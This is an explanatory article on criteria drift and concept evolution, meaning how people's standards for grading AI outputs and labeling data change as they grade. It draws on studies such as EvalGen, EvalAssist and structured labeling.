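# Criteria drift and concept evolution when people grade AI outputs

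## What are criteria drift and concept evolution?

Criteria drift is a change in a person's standard for grading an AI model's outputs, caused by the grading itself. Somebody starts with an idea of what a good answer looks like, reads forty answers, and ends with a different idea. Researchers who study how people label data for machine learning had described the same thing ten years earlier and called it concept evolution. It matters because developers use people's grades to decide whether an AI system works, and the early grades may rest on a standard that the grader later dropped.

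### How people grade AI outputs

An online shop might use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to draft replies to customers' emails. Each draft reply is an *output*, which is whatever the model returns for one input. A support manager reads some of the replies and marks each one good or bad. The mark she records is a *label*. Her *criteria* are the requirements a reply must meet to count as good: it must answer the customer's question, its facts must match the shop's policy, and its tone must be polite.

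The model drafts thousands of replies a week, and the manager cannot read them all, so the shop uses a *judge* to grade the rest. A judge is a language model that grades a model's outputs. It follows a *judge prompt*, the written instructions on what to check. Judges make mistakes too, so the shop uses *validation* to test whether this one grades as the manager would. The manager labels 100 replies, the judge grades the same 100, and a developer compares the verdicts. Raw agreement can overstate how well the judge matches the manager. If each calls 90 per cent of replies good, they will agree on about 82 per cent by chance alone, so developers often report a figure that corrects for chance.

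When several people rate the same outputs, developers validating an LLM judge commonly combine the ratings into a single "gold" label for each item and score the judge against it, as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes. Whether the labels come from one person or several, developers treat them as *ground truth*, the correct answers against which they score everything else.

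All of this assumes that the manager has a standard before she reads the first reply and that it stays the same through the last. If so, the third reply would get the same label if she read it ninety-third. Several fields have made similar assumptions. In active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the program selects the examples to be labeled, researchers call the labeler an "oracle", a source that gives the answer whenever it is queried. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Power to the People*, object that users are people, not oracles. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, say that builders of AI systems that propose research ideas treat scientists' ratings as a fixed "gold standard". Ellen Voorhees, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, wrote in 2000 that the test collections used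 in search engine research represent a user's interest as a static set of decisions, although a real user's sense of what is relevant changes as she reads. The lawyer Ralph Losey quotes the passage in an article on how people who review documents for a lawsuit change their minds.

### Where the two names come from

Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) introduced *concept evolution*, the older of the two terms, in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. A "concept" is a person's abstract notion of the category she is labeling for, such as spam email or travel-related web pages, and it evolves when that notion changes as she labels. *Machine Teaching* (2017) gives the example of someone who is teaching a program to recognize web pages about gardening. She labels the pages of botanical gardens as gardening, then later decides that they don't belong. The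 pages haven't changed, but her old labels now contradict her new ones, so a program that learns from both receives inconsistent examples of a category that its designers assumed to be fixed.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?*. Their paper presents EvalGen, a tool that asks people to grade outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and uses the grades to choose among automated checks. They write that "users need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps users define criteria". *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for steering AI scoring, credits them with the term and contrasts criteria drift with software that requires people to write down all their criteria before they have seen any outputs.

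Criteria drift and concept evolution are similar because grading AI replies is a kind of labeling, with "good reply" as a category like "spam". What is true of labelers should therefore mostly be true of graders. One difference seems important, which is that people who sort spam take the emails as they come, while people who grade AI outputs can often rewrite the model's prompt or swap the model, and so get new kinds of outputs to grade. Shankar and colleagues warn that any such change to the system can make the criteria shift again. "Evolution" sounds like progress and "drift" like carelessness, but neither definition implies that the later standard is better or worse.

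The older term, "concept evolution," has a second meaning in research on data streams, where programs classify records that arrive continuously. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) defines it as the appearance of new classes in the stream. This meaning doesn't involve changes in the labeler's thinking. An example would be a support inbox that begins to receive complaints about a product launched last week.

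### Three forms of change

The shop manager's standard can change in three ways. Suppose she labels a reply good only when it meets every criterion on her list. For each criterion, let q(x) be how well she thinks reply x does, and let r be her *acceptance threshold*, or how good a reply must be for her to accept it. Reply x meets the criterion when q(x) ≥ r. Her standard changes if the list, q or r changes.

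**She adds a criterion.** The thirtieth reply includes the sentence "You will have your refund by Friday." It is polite, it answers the question, and the shop does owe the refund. But the customer's bank decides when the money arrives, and the manager realizes that replies shouldn't promise anything the shop can't guarantee. She didn't check the first twenty-nine replies for this because she hadn't thought of it yet. Because a good reply must meet every criterion, adding one can only change labels from good to bad. Dropping a criterion has the opposite effect.

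**She reinterprets a criterion.** A customer asks where his parcel is but gives no order number, and the reply asks him for it. At first, the manager marks such replies bad because they don't say where the parcel is. Some forty replies later, she has concluded that asking for the missing detail is the only useful answer available, so she accepts it. She has also stopped accepting replies that recite the shop's usual delivery times, which now seem evasive to her. Her list still says "answers the customer's question", but she interprets it differently. This means q has changed, and labels can flip from bad to good and from good to bad at the same time.

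**The grader moves the acceptance threshold.** On the first morning, she passes the reply "Your parcel ships Tuesday" as polite enough. After reading many replies that thank the customer and apologize for the wait, she finds the same reply curt and marks it bad. She still means the same thing by politeness and would still rank the replies in the same order from rude to warm, but her cut-off has moved. Labels change only for replies that fall between the old and new cut-offs, and they all change in the same direction.

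Shankar and colleagues describe how graders add and reinterpret criteria. The threshold comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which studies Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. A visitor can prefer either answer, declare a tie, or vote that both are bad. In the paper's model of voting, the visitor votes "both are bad" when even the better answer falls short of r. Chen and colleagues distinguish a higher threshold from closer scrutiny. A manager who starts checking every date against the shipping calendar will notice more errors in the same replies, which lowers q but doesn't change r. They call both kinds of grader "pickier", and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which change has happened.

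It can also be hard to tell a new reading of a criterion from a new threshold. If the manager first requires a reply to answer every question in the email and later requires it to answer only most of them, either description is fair. It usually helps to ask whether she would now rank the replies in a different order, because a threshold can move without changing the ranking.

That is also why it matters whether a verdict is *absolute* ("this reply is acceptable") or *relative* ("this reply is better than that one"). Chen and colleagues argue from the theory of comparative judgment that a person choosing between two answers side by side does not need to keep a standard in mind, so a moving threshold should leave her choice largely unchanged. The other forms of change can still alter relative verdicts. Once the manager objects to promises that the shop cannot guarantee, the reply that used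 to win because it named a day for the refund will lose.

Zhang and colleagues, who work with ratings on a scale, instead distinguish changes in raters' overall leniency or strictness from changes in the relative importance of their criteria. Strictness corresponds roughly to the threshold. Relative importance doesn't apply to a rule that requires every criterion equally, but many graders let strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. For them, a new criterion is one whose weight has risen from zero.

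After any of these changes, the manager has *early labels*, which are labels she gave before she last changed her criteria. If she added a criterion at the thirtieth reply and raised her threshold at the sixtieth, her labels on the first fifty-nine replies are all early, including those she gave after adding the criterion. Many early labels would stay the same if she graded the replies again, but she can't know which ones without checking the replies again.

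### What else can make labels change

With **random inconsistency**, the manager may pass a reply on Tuesday and fail it on Thursday because she skimmed it, hit the wrong button, or found it so close to her threshold that either verdict would do. *Test-retest reliability* is the degree to which one person's verdicts on the same items agree at two different times. Careless slips and a changed standard both lower it, so a low figure does not identify the cause. The direction of the changes helps somewhat, because slips tend to go both ways and roughly cancel, whereas a raised threshold pushes labels toward "bad". But slips can also become more frequent over time. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) mentions that a human labeler may get tired and make more mistakes, and it distinguishes this from a change in the correct answer. The manager will take back a slip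 if somebody shows it to her, but she can defend an early label because it followed the standard she held at the time.

**Disagreement between people.** Two managers may grade differently for years without either one's standard changing. Specialists in educational measurement call a rater's strictness compared with other raters *severity*, and distinguish it from drift, which is a change in one rater's grading over time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applies both ideas to AI judges. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) reviews research on how datasets should handle differing opinions among the people who label them, and *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) traces some inconsistent labels to incomplete or ambiguous guidelines that workers read differently. Disagreement is easy to mistake for drift when the staff changes. If a stricter manager takes over the grading in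 March, the share of good labels falls even though nobody's standard has changed. Detecting criteria drift therefore requires following the same person over time.

**A change in the model or the data.** A company can update the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and customers can start to write about different things. In machine learning, *concept drift* means a change in the data that a program has to classify. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In virtual drift, only the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, as when the shop gets more emails about late parcels in December. In real drift, the probability of label y given input x, P(y|x), changes. For example, after the shop switches to a slower carrier, a reply that quotes three days for delivery is false, though it was correct last month.

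Criteria drift produces the same pattern as real drift, because y is whatever the manager recorded. In both cases the same reply gets a different label, and the formula doesn't distinguish a change in the world from a change in her criteria. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) has a separate heading for "manual labeling drift", which it links to the task and the labelers' cognitive states, and says earlier work on concept drift had not dealt with it adequately. *Frozen reference items*, which are unchanged outputs that the person grades again in each period, can separate the two causes. For instance, the shop could mix the same twenty replies from January, unmarked, into every month's batch. If her labels on those replies shift, a change in the model cannot be the reason. The shop has to choose replies whose correctness doesn't depend on the carrier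 or the price list.

A new model can also cause criteria drift, since its outputs may have faults that the manager hasn't seen before. Her standard then changes at the same time as the model. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) questions whether a person who revises her criteria in such cases has really changed her standard or is only reacting to the peculiarities of the outputs in front of her. Sunkavalli examines what happens when the provider of a judge replaces one version with another, which changes the judge's verdicts but not the manager's standard.

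**A change of policy from outside.** On 1 March the shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30. Replies that promise 60 days are now bad, although the manager's criterion, that the facts must match the policy, hasn't changed. Because the change has a date and a written text, the old labels are easier to repair than after criteria drift, which is not announced and which the manager may not notice when it happens. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) splits such revisions into a part that a program can apply by itself and a part that needs human judgment. For example, a simple search will find most of the replies that mention 60 days, but if the new policy also tells staff to sound less defensive, someone has to reread the replies.

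In legal work, the two even share a name. Losey uses "concept drift" for any change in what counts as relevant during the review of documents for a lawsuit, whether it comes from trying to apply an abstract idea of relevance to particular documents or from new evidence, stipulations and court orders. The shop manager at the thirtieth reply was like a reviewer who changes her mind because of the documents, not one who obeys a court order.

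## What happens to people's criteria as they grade AI outputs?

People add criteria as they grade and reinterpret the ones they already have, often within minutes. In the EvalGen study by Shankar and colleagues, five of nine practitioners did both in a single session. Researchers have since seen people revise their criteria in several other settings. It is harder to tell whether the person's standard changed each time, because people also rewrite criteria to fit a few odd outputs or to get better verdicts from an AI judge.

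### How EvalGen works

EvalGen extends ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts. The user supplies a prompt and a batch of outputs, and GPT-4 proposes pass/fail criteria based on the prompt. The user can edit or delete these and add her own. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. A check can be a short Python program, which suits a word limit, or a prompt asking a language model to judge the output, which suits something like tone.

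EvalGen takes a while to write and run its checks, so in the meantime it shows the user one output at a time and asks for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, she can type what was wrong. When she stops grading, for each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate check that best matches her grades.

She then sees a "report card" with two main figures. Coverage, C, is the share of the outputs she labeled bad that at least one check rejects. The false failure rate, F, is the share of the outputs she labeled good that at least one check rejects. Shankar and colleagues combine them into one score:

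alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

Suppose she labels 8 of 20 outputs bad and the other 12 good. If the checks reject 6 of the 8 bad ones and 3 of the 12 good ones, C is 0.75, F is 0.25 and alignment is 0.75.

The score treats the grader's labels as correct, and EvalGen counts a thumbs-up as a pass on every criterion. If her criteria drift, so that she gives an output a thumbs-up and only later thinks of a criterion that it breaks, her old label counts against any check that enforces the new criterion.

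### Nine practitioners and a hundred tweets

Shankar and colleagues recruited through a Twitter post and took the first nine respondents who had built language model systems for a company or product. They included software engineers, machine learning scientists, startup executives and consultants. Because such people often cannot share their employers' data, the researchers supplied the task. They had instructed GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence, and not extract hashtags as entities. Participants could change the prompt. Three did, and one of them switched the task to sentiment analysis.

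Each participant used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes on a video call, thinking aloud while the researchers took notes, and then had a ten-minute interview. Most began by looking over the table of outputs. Six then asked EvalGen to suggest criteria, and a seventh wrote one criterion before asking. The other two, P4 and P9, graded some outputs first. Once they had suggestions, participants usually removed some and added one or two of their own. Some graded for as long as ten minutes, and others stopped after ten outputs.

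The researchers describe a "catch-22" in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to find their criteria. In the sessions, explaining why a bad output was bad helped participants spell out their criteria. A person can start with a rough idea, grade a few outputs and revise the idea, but the first labels then rest on the roughest version of the criteria. Five participants sounded unsure as they graded, saying things like "I guess" in a questioning tone.

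Two kinds of change followed, and the paper lists the same five people (P2, P5, P6, P8 and P9) for both. One was that they wanted to add criteria when they came across a new type of bad output. EvalGen didn't let them do this while grading. They had to wait for the checks to finish running, go past the report card and start the process again.

Participants also reinterpreted their existing criteria. P2 and P8 both required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they labeled an output bad if even one wasn't. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied from output to output, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

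The hashtag rule caused more trouble. P7 noticed that some outputs copied a hashtag from the tweet, such as "#justdoit", while others dropped only the symbol, turning "#Nike" into "Nike". P7 began to wonder whether an entity taken from a hashtag was acceptable without the "#". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," P7 said. P5 had the same doubt and eventually decided that nothing from a hashtag should count, so "#Nike" in a tweet should not produce "Nike". P9 wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave P5 and P9 the same check, a program that looked for the "#" character, which matched P9's labels but not P5's.

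Shankar and colleagues say P5's case can count as criteria drift, since P5 refined the criterion only after grading several outputs. The case is mild, though, because the instruction not to "extract hashtags as entities" was ambiguous from the start, and P5 and P7 may have been discovering this more than changing their minds. Neither had written the instruction, so neither had a settled intention behind it.

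Relaxing the proper-noun criterion from "all" to "most" can only turn bad labels into good ones, while adding a criterion can only turn good labels into bad ones. Someone who makes both changes in one session could end up with about the same share of good labels as before, even though many individual labels would now be different, so a developer who tracked only that share would miss the changes.

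Labels can also hide drift completely. P8 mentioned twice giving an output a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, not because the output was bad. Shankar and colleagues remark that this is perhaps good labeling practice but bad for alignment. Counting changed labels would therefore understate how often people's standards change, because some people will keep applying a standard they no longer believe in.

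### Does grading first solve the problem?

One response to the circularity is to look at some outputs before writing any criteria, as P4 and P9 did. They labeled five to ten outputs, two to four of them bad, and then asked EvalGen for suggestions. Both found it useful. In the longer preprint of the paper, P9 says they chose this route because it seemed to need the least thinking, then realized it had turned up rules that weren't in the prompt. P2, who hadn't graded first, told the researchers, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

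However, Shankar and colleagues report that people who graded first still refined their criteria as they went on and changed earlier grades. P9 is among the five participants the paper lists as making both kinds of change, and P4 is not. Two people are too few to show whether grading first reduces later changes, but P9's case shows that grading five or ten outputs may not be enough to settle a person's criteria.

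At the end, participants rated the statement "I felt like the assertions aligned with my grades" from 1 to 7, where 7 was best and "assertions" meant the checks. The nine ratings were 6, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 and 5, with a median of 4. The preprint attributes the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. The published version drops that sentence, which seems wise, because the ratings have no consistent relationship with drift. The five participants listed as drifters gave an average of 4.0, and the other four gave 3.5. If P7 also counts as a drifter because of the hashtags, the averages are 3.5 for the drifters and 4.3 for the rest.

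Four participants were also confused that their grades seemed to have little effect on some of the checks. When GPT-4 misread a criterion, all its candidate programs were wrong in a similar way, so more grading couldn't produce a good one. Three participants found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and would have preferred to grade one criterion at a time. Some criteria might look unstable only because people forget them while grading.

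### What the EvalGen study cannot show

The study shows that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is. Its nine participants had answered a post about the problem EvalGen addresses, so they may have been unusually thoughtful about how they grade. They also worked on somebody else's task, with no customers or company policy to give them firm views about what counts as an entity in a tweet. A support manager who has answered customers' emails for ten years might start with a steadier standard.

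The study also had no comparison group that graded the same outputs without EvalGen or with a fixed list of criteria. EvalGen gives people a list of criteria to edit and asks what was wrong with each bad output, which may have prompted some of the refinement. It may also have limited refinement, because people had to restart the process to add a criterion. Only three of the nine went back to revise their criteria and checks, although more than half said they would have liked to do more with more time.

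The paper reports that several people went back and changed their grades, but not how many grades they changed or in which direction. No one graded the same tweets again a week later.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if people had graded for another hour or two, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would keep arriving. Their argument is reasonable, but nobody in the study graded for long enough to test it.

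The same paper contains an experiment that depends on labels not changing. Before the user study, the researchers tested how well EvalGen chooses checks on outputs from two other tasks: 84 summaries of information from doctor-patient calls and 100 descriptions of Amazon products. Two of the authors labeled every output, and the experiment treats their labels as ground truth. The researchers gave EvalGen 16 labels for each task and compared it with SPADE, an earlier system that picks its criteria without asking the user.

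On the medical task, both systems caught 33 per cent of the bad outputs and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the good ones, though EvalGen used three checks and SPADE five. On the product task, EvalGen caught 73 per cent of the bad outputs with four checks, and SPADE caught 49 per cent with nine. Both wrongly rejected 39 per cent of the good ones. The paper mentions no second round of labeling by the two authors. If their criteria changed as they labeled the 184 outputs, as the participants' criteria did, some of the labels behind these percentages reflect criteria they had since revised. The comparison between the systems may well still hold, since both were scored against the same labels, but the percentages themselves are less reliable than they look.

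### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

A cleaner way to observe the change is to have people write down their criteria before seeing any outputs, then revise them after seeing some. Annalisa Szymanski and four colleagues did this for nutrition and math teaching in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited ten experts, five registered dietitians and five math teachers, and ten lay users who had consulted a dietitian or nutritionist, or had got help from a tutor or teaching assistant. Five language models did the same exercise.

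Each participant worked through three scenarios in one field. The nutrition scenarios were breakfast recommendations, diet advice for someone with Crohn's disease, and weight loss, and the math scenarios were giving a hint, correcting an error, and explaining a concept. For each scenario, participants read only the prompt and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers, from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and spent about fifteen minutes refining the criteria or adding more. The order of the scenarios varied between participants, and they did not have to give a verdict on each answer. The models wrote their first criteria from the prompt alone, and later received those criteria together with the same three answers.

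Szymanski and colleagues report the average number of criteria per person or per model for each theme, such as accuracy of dietary information or tone. Adding these averages across themes gives the following totals. The "after" columns count new and refined criteria.

| Who wrote them | Nutrition, before outputs | Nutrition, after outputs | Math, before outputs | Math, after outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
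| Experts | 22.4 | 25.6 | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| Lay users | 19.2 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| Language models | 27.2 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

Although the experts had years of training and had already written long lists of criteria, they wrote or rewrote more criteria after reading three answers than they had written before. This is strong evidence that even someone who knows the field well can't settle the criteria in advance. But the numbers overstate the change in one respect, because they count small edits along with new requirements. We can't tell from them how many criteria were entirely new.

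The content of the experts' criteria changed too. Before seeing outputs, the dietitians wrote about precise thresholds for sugar, fiber and protein, and wanted the AI to ask the user follow-up questions. None wrote a criterion about whether the answer was easy to understand, but after seeing outputs they averaged 4.2 such criteria each. Visual formatting, which lay users had cared about from the beginning, went from no criteria to an average of 1.4 per dietitian and 1.8 per math teacher.

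Many of the criteria that people add after reading AI answers come from a fault in a particular answer. One dietitian read an answer that recommended diets she considered potentially harmful, and added that the response "should not include paleo diet". A math teacher read a long-winded explanation of the discriminant, the part of the quadratic formula that determines how many solutions there are, and added that the answer shouldn't describe what the discriminant does. Other criteria come from something an answer did well. After reading an answer that opened by saying a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added that responses should say right away whether a food is ideal. Experts who had not asked for an encouraging tone in nutrition answers added that criterion after reading encouraging ones.

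The three groups' criteria became more alike because they had all read the same three answers. Szymanski and colleagues therefore question whether all of the change is real criteria drift. They compare it with overfitting in machine learning, where a model adapts so closely to its training examples that it does badly on new ones. They also point to psychological research on belief updating, which predicts that people who see the same evidence will shift in similar directions.

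Their experiment can't answer the question because everybody saw the same outputs. A better test would give half the dietitians one set of answers and the other half a different set. If both halves ended up with a rule about reading ease, the rule would be something dietitians care about once an output reminds them of it. If only the half that had seen a long-winded answer wrote a rule against long-windedness, the rule would probably come more from the sample. A third group could spend the extra fifteen minutes rereading the prompt with no outputs, to show how many late criteria come from having longer to think. The researchers also asked people to refine or add criteria, and some participants might otherwise have left their lists alone.

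The models make the overfitting worry more concrete, because in the second round they mostly turned features of the answers into criteria. One math answer multiplied both sides of an equation by 4 to clear the fractions, and a model then added the criterion that the response identify multiplying by 4 as the next step. After an answer mentioned one cereal's high sugar content, a model added a criterion about it, though a dietitian had required answers to state sugar content before seeing any of them. According to Szymanski and colleagues, the models did not write new criteria about what was missing or wrong, which the experts and lay users often did.

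Three of the five models were grading a set that included one of their own answers. The instructions were also deliberately minimal, so better prompting might help. Still, the result suggests that when a tool drafts criteria by having a model read the outputs, the model may write a mistake the outputs share into the criteria. This is less likely with EvalGen, where GPT-4 drafts the criteria from the prompt.

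### Revising criteria to suit a judge

People who work with an AI judge also have reason to rewrite a criterion when the judge keeps misapplying it. Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, observed 15 practitioners at one company as they wrote and tested criteria for a judge. Their tool lets a user enter a few outputs, write a criterion, record the verdict she expects for each output, and run the judge. She then sees where the judge's verdicts matched hers, reads its explanations, and can change the criterion and run the judge again.

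Each participant did six tasks. They judged summaries of an article, office party emails meant to be inclusive, and a chatbot's answers to questions about company policy. They did each kind of task twice, once with absolute verdicts on a scale they defined and once with relative verdicts, in which the judge compared outputs in pairs.

Under absolute verdicts, participants most often revised a criterion by making its definition more specific (37 per cent of changes), followed by switching to a different judge model (18 per cent). One participant first required that an email mention different cultures and holidays and not be exclusive to one, then added that it should use words like "holiday" and "festive". Others made a criterion more general, or reduced a three-step scale to yes and no.

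These look like the changes in the EvalGen study, but the motive is often different. EvalAssist warns the user when the judge's verdict depends on the order in which the options appear, and one participant said such a warning had inspired them to simplify and rephrase the criteria. This person was rewording the criteria to make the judge work better, and their own idea of a good summary may not have changed at all. Anyone who measures drift by comparing successive versions of a judge prompt will therefore pick up many edits that don't reflect a change in the person's standard.

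Participants also revised their criteria less than one might expect. The 15 participants ran the judge 131 times over 90 tasks. If everyone ran it at least once per task, only 41 runs were repeats, and some of those tested a different judge with the same criterion. People often wrote a criterion, looked at the result and said they were satisfied. Participants chose when to stop, so the small number of revisions could mean that their criteria were stable or that they didn't look very hard.

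People ran the judge significantly more often with absolute verdicts than with relative ones. That fits the idea that absolute verdicts need more adjusting, but people in that condition also had more to adjust, because they had to define a scale as well as a criterion. The difference therefore doesn't show that relative standards are steadier.

Ashktorab and colleagues also found something close to the overfitting Szymanski and colleagues describe. Participants tended to make criteria so specific that they worked for summaries of one article but failed for summaries of others. The researchers attribute this to the narrow set of examples people saw and recommend showing them more varied ones. A few users instead wrote criteria that were too vague, leaving "inclusive" undefined for the judge.

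The most consequential finding is that some participants changed their expected verdict to match the judge's, especially after reading its explanation. This can be sensible. One participant said the judge had applied their criterion more accurately than they had, and had exposed gaps in their quick assessment. But agreement with the judge rises just as much when a person gives in to a persuasive wrong explanation. In the EvalGen study, participants graded each output before they saw how the checks had ruled on it. EvalAssist showed the labels and the judge's verdicts side by side, so the verdicts could influence the labels. Ashktorab and colleagues don't report how often participants changed their labels to match the judge's, or how often the judge was right when they did.

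### When the goal changes, or the meaning of the words

People can change the task as well as their criteria. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025) presents a tool for building systems in which a language model works through a collection of documents step by step. As the ten people who used it looked at outputs, they went back and forth between refining the task they had set the model and reformulating their goal, because they saw from the outputs what the model couldn't do and what it could do that they hadn't thought to ask for.

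Participants made some of the changes to make grading easier. They asked the model to give its reasons with each answer, or turned an open-ended task into a choice among fixed categories. Suppose the support manager had first wanted a short summary of each complaint, then decided to have the model sort the complaints into "late", "damaged" and "wrong item". Her old labels would still be accurate, but she would no longer need the summaries they applied to. The DocWrangler study does not count changed criteria or changed labels, so it identifies another kind of change but doesn't estimate its size.

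In all these studies, people wrote or edited their own criteria. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) studied evaluators who scored outputs against a set of named criteria over three rounds, and it suggests that the way people apply criteria can shift even when they share the same terms. Evaluators confused the criteria with one another, and the confusions differed between rounds. In the first round, they confused whether an answer was up to date with how deep it was. In the second, they confused it with whether the answer was well grounded. Several criteria merged into a few overall impressions, and evaluators relied on surface cues such as an answer's length and number of references.

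The evaluators also gave different explanations for scores they all agreed on. Matching scores are therefore weak evidence that two people, or one person at two different times, used the same criteria.

*Plausibility as Failure* lists "evaluation drift" and disagreement across rounds among its patterns, but it offers limited evidence of drift in the strict sense. The third round used a simpler, more analytical task, so the evaluators' behavior could have changed because the task did. Much of what remained in that round was disagreement between evaluators, who differed in how much ambiguity they tolerated and what they thought was good enough.

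## What did earlier research on labeling data find?

Ten years before the EvalGen study, machine learning researchers measured the same instability in how people label web pages. They found that even experts label the same pages differently a month later, and that people label more consistently if they can sort doubtful cases into named groups and change the label for a whole group at once. Later tools extended this idea to crowds of paid workers and to image classifiers that follow a written definition.

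### Nine experts and the same 200 pages

Kulesza and colleagues ran five experiments on concept evolution, including a controlled lab study. In one experiment, nine machine-learning experts, who knew why consistent labels matter, labeled the same 200 web pages in two sessions four weeks apart. Amershi (2016) reported in a keynote talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, that the experts gave an average of 81.7 per cent of the pages the same label both times, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. About 37 of the 200 labels therefore changed for a typical participant.

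Chance alone would account for some of that agreement, and for more of it if few of the pages belonged to the category. The direction of the changes is more informative. For six of the nine experts, the number of labels that went from yes to no differed significantly from the number that went from no to yes, on a chi-square test of symmetry. If 37 labels changed, the smallest significant split at the usual 5 per cent level would be 25 to 12. Careless slips roughly cancel out, so something more systematic was affecting most of the experts' labels. The other three may also have changed their standards, in ways that happened to balance out.

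The four-week gap makes the result harder to interpret. An expert's idea of the category may have developed while she read the first 200 pages, or she may have forgotten where she had drawn the line and drawn it again somewhere else. Either would produce a systematic change between sessions, but only the first is concept evolution as Kulesza and colleagues define it. The experiment shows that the experts had no fixed standard they could return to after a month, but it provides less evidence about how quickly the standard moved while they were labeling.

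Amershi, one of the paper's authors, worked in a Microsoft group devoted to *machine teaching*. Much machine learning research takes the labeled data as given and tries to improve the algorithm that learns from it. Amershi argued that in practice, people usually take the algorithm as given and spend most of their effort on the data. Machine teaching researchers therefore treat labelers as teachers and study how to make them more productive. They expect a labeler's idea of the category to take shape as she teaches.

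If inconsistent labels are random errors, collecting several labels for each page and taking the majority will remove most of them. But if the labeler has changed her mind, as with the botanical gardens, combining her old and new labels mixes two standards. She needs a way to find and change the old labels.

### How structured labeling works

Ordinary labeling tools make this difficult. In Amershi's example, a person sorts items one at a time into "cat" and "not cat". If she sees a poster of a cat, she has to decide at once whether it counts. When another poster appears twenty items later, she may not remember what she decided, and the tool doesn't remind her.

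Kulesza and colleagues proposed an alternative, *structured labeling*, which keeps the two categories but lets her make groups inside them. She puts the obvious cases under "definitely cat" or "definitely not cat" and the poster in a new group called "cat poster". She might make separate groups for lions and blogs. She still has to put each group somewhere, but she can treat that choice as provisional and postpone the real decision until she has seen more posters.

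When the second poster arrives, the named group reminds her of the first, and she can add the second to the same group. If she later decides that posters don't count as cats, she moves the whole group to the other category, which changes all its labels at once. She can also merge two groups or split one that mixes different things. For example, she might split a group of photographs and drawings of lions if she decides that photographs count and drawings don't.

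A second version, assisted structured labeling, recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items to help the user decide. A patent with nearly the same title as the paper, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, describes how such a program can compare the new item with items the user has already grouped, or with a group as a whole, and suggest the most similar group.

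One of the measures it names is cosine similarity. The program represents each page as a list of numbers, one for each word, with higher numbers for words that are frequent on that page but rare on others. For two pages a and b, the similarity is:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For the top of the fraction, the program multiplies the two numbers for each word and adds up the results. The bottom adjusts for the size of the two lists. Suppose the program tracks only the words "lion", "savanna" and "poster". A new page scores (3, 0, 1), a page in the lions group scores (2, 1, 0), and a page in the cat poster group scores (1, 0, 4). The new page's similarity is about 0.85 with the lions page and 0.54 with the cat poster page, so the program suggests the lions group. The patent also covers automatic summaries, which describe a group using search terms associated with its pages.

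The suggestions can only be as good as the measure of similarity. Two pages about gardens may use nearly the same words even though one sells plants and the other sells tickets, and the labeler may care about that difference. She can reject a suggestion, but a program that keeps proposing the same way of dividing the pages could influence how she sees the category.

### Did it help?

According to Amershi, people revised their labels significantly more with structured labeling than with traditional labeling. They also labeled more consistently with it and preferred it. She reported p-values below 0.04 for consistency, number of revisions and number of groups. She credited the improvement to the groups, which make earlier decisions visible and help people remember them.

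People became more consistent while changing more labels. This is reassuring, because a tool could probably also make people more consistent by showing a labeler her first decision about posters and urging her to stick to it, even if she had come to regret it. P8 in the EvalGen study did something similar without any urging, by giving a bad grade just to match earlier ones. The increase in revisions isn't conclusive, though, because moving a group can change many labels in one step, and a revision may be no better than the decision it replaces.

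Consistent labels can also be wrong, as when a labeler puts every botanical garden in one group and gives the group the wrong label. But that mistake is easier to fix, because it comes from a single decision about a named group. Amershi added that the groups contain information that plain labels lack. For instance, a developer could check a classifier's accuracy on each group separately and find that most of its errors are on posters.

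### Leaving the boundary open

Structured labeling was designed for one person working out what she wants, but many datasets are labeled by crowds of online workers who have to work out what somebody else wants. The usual solution is to give them detailed guidelines, but Chang and colleagues point out that comprehensive guidelines can be prohibitively difficult to write, even for a concept that seems simple. Screening out workers whose answers differ from the rest doesn't solve the problem either, because it can penalize honest workers.

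Their system, Revolt, uses the disagreements instead. Several workers label each item, and the system accepts any label they agree on. If they disagree, it treats the item as ambiguous, and the workers explain their choices and group similar ambiguous items together. The person who commissioned the labels can then decide which groups belong in the category.

She can also change that decision later without paying for new labels. If the workers found five ambiguous groups, and she can include or exclude each one, the same labels are enough for 2⁵, or 32, versions of the category. With ordinary labels, she would have had to choose one version before the work began, and changing it would have meant having at least some of the items labeled again.

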